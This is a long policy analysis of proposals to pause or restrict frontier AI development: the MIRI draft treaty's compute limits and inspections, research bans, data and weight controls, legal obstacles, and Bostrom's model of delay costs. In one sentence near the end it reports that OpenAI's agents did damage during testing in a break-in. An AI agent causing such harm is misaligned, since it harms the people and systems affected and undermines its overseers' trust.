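Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed proposal for a halt. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body in charge of the agreement's day-to-day operation.

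| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with over $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with over $10^{23}$ | Banned |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with less than $10^{22}$ | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

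These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals whose bans begin at $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a capability that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would fall below their limit in about two and a half years.

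Governments would have 120 days to find every large cluster and move it to a declared facility. They would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to these facilities and could demand to visit suspicious sites elsewhere. Military data centres might get fewer visits from foreigners and more automated monitoring. This would make the agreement easier to accept, but it would also make those data centres an obvious place for a government to cheat.

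The draft also restricts research, because better methods could increase capabilities even if compute were limited. The restrictions cover training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Governments would have to penalise prohibited research and could not fund it, teach it or let anyone publish it.

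Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research prohibitions voluntarily. Asilomar is weak support for this plan, because AI researchers would have to give up the central work of their field with no set date for resuming it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their plan. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the monitoring, though they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Because existing chips would survive, a country that left the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. The plan also depends on AI continuing to need a lot of computing power. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the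 will to adopt it.

### Can anyone police ideas and small experiments?

Officials would enforce the research ban by interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. The draft cites a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

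Monitoring researchers could help expose secret AI projects because frontier development depends on relatively few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. If well-known AI researchers suddenly fell silent, rivals could infer that such a project was under way, as Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 after noticing that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

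The strongest objection is that a good idea may need only one person and a computer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments of no more than $10^{18}$ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single H100 could complete the largest in about 17 minutes, and that an unmonitored cluster of 16 could run nearly 1,400 a day. The transformer's advantage was visible in runs that would take one chip about 30 seconds. An inspector could not distinguish such experiments from a student's homework. Scher and colleagues concede that a search for an alternative to today's methods might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Barnett, who helped write the draft, adds that a government unwilling to open its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open its classified research programmes, even if it has nothing to hide.

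However, an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Ho is wary of extrapolating that study's results from $10^{18}$ operations to $10^{23}$, a hundred thousand times as many. A developer who wanted to be sure would need a much larger run, which inspectors would have a better chance of detecting. The draft agreement limits medium-sized runs to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would itself be evidence of illegal research. Even though nobody can stop people from thinking of new ideas, limits on chips could therefore keep many of those ideas from being used.

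This defence fails if an idea saves so much compute that nobody needs a monitored cluster to use it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would. Another such invention could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

Restrictions on publishing are easier to enforce, leaving aside whether the law permits them, because any breach is public. They would slow the spread of new methods to people outside the leading companies, but those companies could continue the same research in private.

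### Steering AI by its data

Restricting data could keep a model from learning a particular dangerous skill while leaving other AI research alone. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues asked governments and research funders to limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could help people misuse AI, for example to develop biological weapons. They want almost all other biological data to stay open, and governments to review the restrictions regularly. The proposal builds on one of the entreaties from the 2025 Asilomar meeting, which more than 100 researchers endorsed.

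Funders could enforce such a rule through their grants, as the NIH did. It would work best for data that scientists have not yet produced or shared, since nobody can recall copies that are already public. It would also burden few researchers, because most biologists and AI developers would never need the restricted data.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried something similar without a government rule when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was far better at hacking even without the material. This may be because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which no developer would want to remove.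 Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough chips can try to teach it what the company left out. Filtering data may work better for biology, where a skill can depend on facts that appear in few places.

Distillation poses a different problem because the training data are another company's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors. Three American security agencies have accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an American official who calls distillation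 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. A company can watch for suspicious accounts, but it cannot easily tell whether a customer is using an answer or training on it.

### Model weights

Once a dangerous model exists, restricting it means controlling the file that holds its weights. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer publishes the weights, the breach is obvious but nobody can undo it. Someone who steals the weights or secretly keeps them may leave no visible sign.

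Deleting a model does not solve the problem, because its owner can't prove that no copy survives. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than rely on containing them afterwards. Containment would require monitoring every small cluster able to run the model, including those hardest to find.

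### Automated AI research

"Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to pace "automated AI development", as Nolan reports, not AI in general. A rule could require developers to wait before using a new model in research, as Amodei proposes, or limit the computing power they use for that research.

Compliance would be hard to check, because AI research looks much like other programming. Outsiders can measure some of it where the code is public. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added code that would normally take very high effort on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Nobody outside the companies can make the same measurement for the private code that trains frontier models. An inspector would need access to records of what the models were doing, or a way to verify that the chips were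 running only approved models.

Automation also weakens the MIRI draft. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they assumed that existing models could not speed up AI research much by themselves, so inspectors could let people keep using them. But if models like OpenAI's automated research intern remained in use, interviews with a few thousand human researchers would miss a growing share of the research. Barnett concludes that automated research would make restraint much harder.

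Limits on chips might still slow automated researchers, who need computing power to run experiments. Economists and forecasters use a number, $r$ (not the yearly factor used above), to measure how much software improves as research effort grows. If $r$ is above 1, progress could keep accelerating without any new chips. Ho says estimates fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that these estimates are probably too high for a world with little growth in compute, since they come from a period when compute was growing quickly. But it also lists ways round a shortage of chips, including cheaper experiments, better predictions from small ones, and discoveries that need no experiments at all. In a report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell suggests that the need for coordination could also limit progress, since even millions of virtual researchers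 would have to divide up their work and fit the results together.

A cap on the chips used for experiments would be easier to verify than a rule about what models may work on, but nobody knows how much a cap would slow research.

### How long others would have to respond

Detecting a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from the leader's advances, and that source runs out.

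The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips, which lets whoever cheats later move faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. As the response time shrinks, each side needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

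The dates depend on Gan's illustrative values, including a doubling of compute every six months. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, which would give an agreement more time. The parties could also delay those dates by limiting chip production, the part of the system that inspectors could monitor most easily. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

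## What would restricting AI research cost, and what does the law forbid?

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit on AI research, governments might lack the legal power to impose it, or it might do more harm than it prevented. In the United States, the legal obstacles depend largely on whether the government is restricting what researchers publish, what they do or what it pays for.

### Code, experiments and free speech

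In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one in 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the First Amendment protects it, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much freedom to block speech in advance. The court then withdrew the opinion so more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. People often cite *Bernstein* as if it had settled that code is speech, although the opinion never became binding.

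Other appeals courts agreed that the First Amendment covers code, but they let the government regulate what code does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court applied this reasoning to encryption software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), judges upheld an order barring a hackers' magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. They accepted that the program was speech, but said the law targeted its ability to unlock discs.

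On this reasoning, a developer would have a weak case against a limit on training compute. Running thousands of chips for months is conduct, and the limit would apply regardless of the developer's ideas. Some legal scholars argue that experiments deserve protection because nobody can publish results without them, but the Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to experiment. Model weights are harder to classify because people publish them much as they publish source code, but nobody can read ideas in them.

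A ban on publishing or teaching AI methods, as in the MIRI draft, would be much harder to defend. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, but the best-known court test of those restrictions, in 1979, was inconclusive. A federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

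The government has more freedom to restrict work that it funds. In 1991 the Supreme Court let it bar doctors in federally funded family-planning projects from advising patients about abortion. Unlike a ban, a grant condition leaves scientists free to do the work with other money. The NIH could therefore restrict recombinant DNA research through its grants, without a new law. But funding conditions have legal limits. Also in 1991, a federal judge struck down an NIH contract term that would have made Stanford researchers get permission before publishing early results on an artificial heart device. For AI, the main limit on funding conditions is practical, since most of the money comes from private investors.

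### Scientific freedom in Europe

Germany's constitution protects research itself as well as publication. Article 5 states that science, research and teaching "shall be free", and it has no clause allowing parliament to limit them by ordinary law. A restriction is lawful only if it protects something else the constitution protects, such as life, health or human dignity, and goes no further than necessary.

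This protection has not stopped Germany from regulating risky science. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of the fields where they grow. It reasoned that parliament has a special duty of care while scientists remain unsure of the long-term effects. A government could use the same argument for precautions against AI before anyone had proved the danger. But a register is a much smaller burden than a ban, possibly for decades, on a line of research, so the court would expect stronger reasons for a ban.

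The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research, and allows limits that are set out in law, are proportionate and respect the essence of the right. EU legislators have been cautious about limiting AI research. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

### Is freedom of inquiry a right?

An older dispute underlies these legal differences, and the recombinant DNA controversy revived it. In 1976 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that thought can claim unlimited freedom because it harms nobody, but that experiments are actions and fall under the same limits as other actions. Two years later the journal *Daedalus* published opposing essays by David Baltimore and Robert Sinsheimer. Baltimore accepted safety rules for hazardous experiments, but opposed letting anyone decide which questions scientists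 may ask. He thought such decisions would reflect the politics of whoever made them and disrupt far more science than intended. Sinsheimer thought scientists were relying on an unproved assumption that nature is resilient enough to survive whatever they discover.

Many defenders of free inquiry follow John Stuart Mill, who valued open discussion largely because it exposes error. On that view, free inquiry is a very good policy that should give way if it is likely to lead to catastrophe. But people need inquiry to find out whether catastrophe is likely. Fredrickson noticed this problem when the NIH's restrictions made the risks of recombinant DNA harder to measure. A broad ban on AI research could similarly block the safety work needed to lift the ban.

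Whether people call freedom of inquiry a right or a policy, they usually accept exceptions to it for good reasons. They differ mainly in how strong those reasons must be. Jonas's distinction works well for a large training run, which could affect people who never agreed to it. It helps less with a new algorithm, which a researcher can work out on paper but which could make every later training run more dangerous.

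### When competitors agree to slow down

A different law applies to companies that want to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But when rivals agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without this weighing.

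*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applied these rules to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| They sign a contract to pause | High, because a court may see a plain restriction of output |
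| They share an auditor and pause when another's model fails | Uncertain, with some chance of the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Companies that agree to restrict research for safety reasons may still break competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recounts, the court rejected any defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". European law is similar. The EU treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

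The issue reached an American court in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his call for slower progress on the 12th, and that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as evidence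 that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Their case therefore depends on whether a public proposal followed by public approval amounts to an agreement. Whatever the court decides, antitrust law discourages the promises that would be most useful in an assurance game. A developer can safely say "we will pause", but risks a lawsuit by saying "we will pause if you do". This may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have announced their delays separately.

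AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) describes an attempt to get one through Congress in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

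Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like this leave more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. These routes suit shared testing better than a joint halt. The safest route to a halt is a law that requires everyone to pause, which also binds companies that would never have signed an agreement.

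### What a year of delay costs

The most serious objection to slowing AI is that people would wait longer for its benefits, and some would die waiting. A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that each year of delay costs a fraction $c$ of everything a good outcome would be worth, and that a delay of $d$ years lowers the chance of catastrophe by $\Delta p$. Delay pays when

$$\Delta p > c \times d$$

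If $c$ is 0.5% and $d$ is two years, a pause breaks even when it cuts the risk by one percentage point. A two-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to 8%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%.

The answer depends heavily on $c$, and people disagree about $c$ mainly because they disagree about whose interests count.

| Basis for $c$ | Cost per year | Break-even for two years |
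|---|---|---|
| All future generations (Bostrom, 2003) | Under a billionth | Almost zero |
| The example above | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |
| Share of people now alive who die each year | About 0.75% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model | 2.5% | 5 percentage points |

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a one-point cut in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many people could live in the future. In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counts only people who are already alive and reaches a very different answer. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

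$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{that is, } x < 97\%$$

He does not conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk, because people can also wait while safety improves. Let $p_0$ be the risk of launching today, $r$ the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to launch is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r} \ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

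or immediately if that is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays in years.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Most of the delays are short because waiting either fixes the problem quickly or achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. But Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. He uses a constant 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. He also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that halves every year rises from 2.6 years to 4.4. If the risk falls by only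 10% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to about eleven years.

In a fuller version, Bostrom allows that safety work may go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so developers who plan to stop at the last moment may stop too late. The summer's break-in supports their objection, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing, before deployment.

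Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic complained that the calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom acknowledges that he left out future generations and that his results do not support any particular policy. His results are still a useful reply to people who assume a pause would do no harm. Most of the harm would fall on the elderly and the seriously ill, who have the most to gain from an early launch.

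### What the simple model leaves out

The break-even rule slightly overstates the case against delay, because delay postpones no benefits if the outcome would have been a catastrophe. If the initial risk is 20%, the exact break-even in the two-year example is about 0.8 percentage points. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI and developing specialised tools, which lowers $c$. The first year of a pause may reduce the risk more than the fifth, so a single figure for $\Delta p$ is little help in deciding how long to wait.

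The rule also assumes that the people deciding care about everyone. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder warns that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival would rationally take larger gambles than are rational for humanity, so better safety methods might encourage them to launch AGI sooner.

Most importantly, a pause might fail and make things worse. Suppose that it works with probability $s$ and otherwise raises the risk by $b$. Delay then pays when

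$$s \times \Delta p - (1-s) \times b > c \times d$$

If a pause has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by three points and a 40% chance of failing and raising it by two, its expected benefit is $1.8 - 0.8 = 1$ point. In the two-year example, that is only enough to break even. Most of the remaining objections are reasons to expect a low $s$ or a high $b$.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

Licensing could protect the companies that already have licences. When Amodei proposed in June 2026 that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that his fears would conveniently crush his competitors. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei has replied to similar critics that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic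 tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Rules that apply only above a high compute threshold spare small firms. But a firm trying to catch up would have to cross the threshold, and would find the cost of compliance harder to bear than an established rival would.

Restricting AI research could also give governments too much power. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it and a faction might use it to seize power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, since between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument supports a halt that covers everyone, including armies, much better than it supports one that exempts them.

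Surveillance is a more immediate worry. Registering large data centres intrudes on very few people, but the MIRI draft would also have officials keep track of thousands of researchers, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, shared international control and openness about how officials use them. They also argue that leaving research alone could eventually lead to more surveillance. If better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed for dangerous AI, people would be able to build it on home computers, and governments would have to monitor those or give up trying to control it. Watching a few thousand specialists might intrude less, provided the research ban worked.

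### Moving abroad, and catching up afterwards

Many people fear that restraint would let less careful developers take the lead, as Maas discusses in his Verfassungsblog essay. Scher and colleagues accept this objection to a pause by the United States alone, and think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that if the United States and China paused together without wider enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. A country acting alone should therefore use a small $d$ when estimating what a pause could achieve. The objection is much weaker against a joint agreement, since few other countries have the chips and skilled people to take over quickly.

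A pause could also end with a sudden jump. Suppose that governments stopped large training runs for two years but let everything else continue. If the supply of computing power doubled every nine months and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers would return with

$$2^{24/9} \times 3^2 \approx 57$$

times the effective compute they had before. Without a pause, they would have reached the same level gradually, so the jump would not by itself put them ahead of where they would have been. What the world would lose is the chance to learn from the models in between. Altman made a similar case for releasing weaker systems first, which Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes with approval. Its author argues that people who want a pause expect near-perfect foresight, and lists earlier predictions of disaster that proved wrong. But poor foresight is also a reason to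 doubt anyone who is confident that the next model will be safe.

Limits on chip production and algorithm research would make the jump smaller, but they would also make the restriction broader and harder to lift. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. Berg's moratorium ended on schedule, but it had a meeting date and many scientists in the field were impatient to resume. Congress has kept renewing its one-year block on trials of edited embryos.
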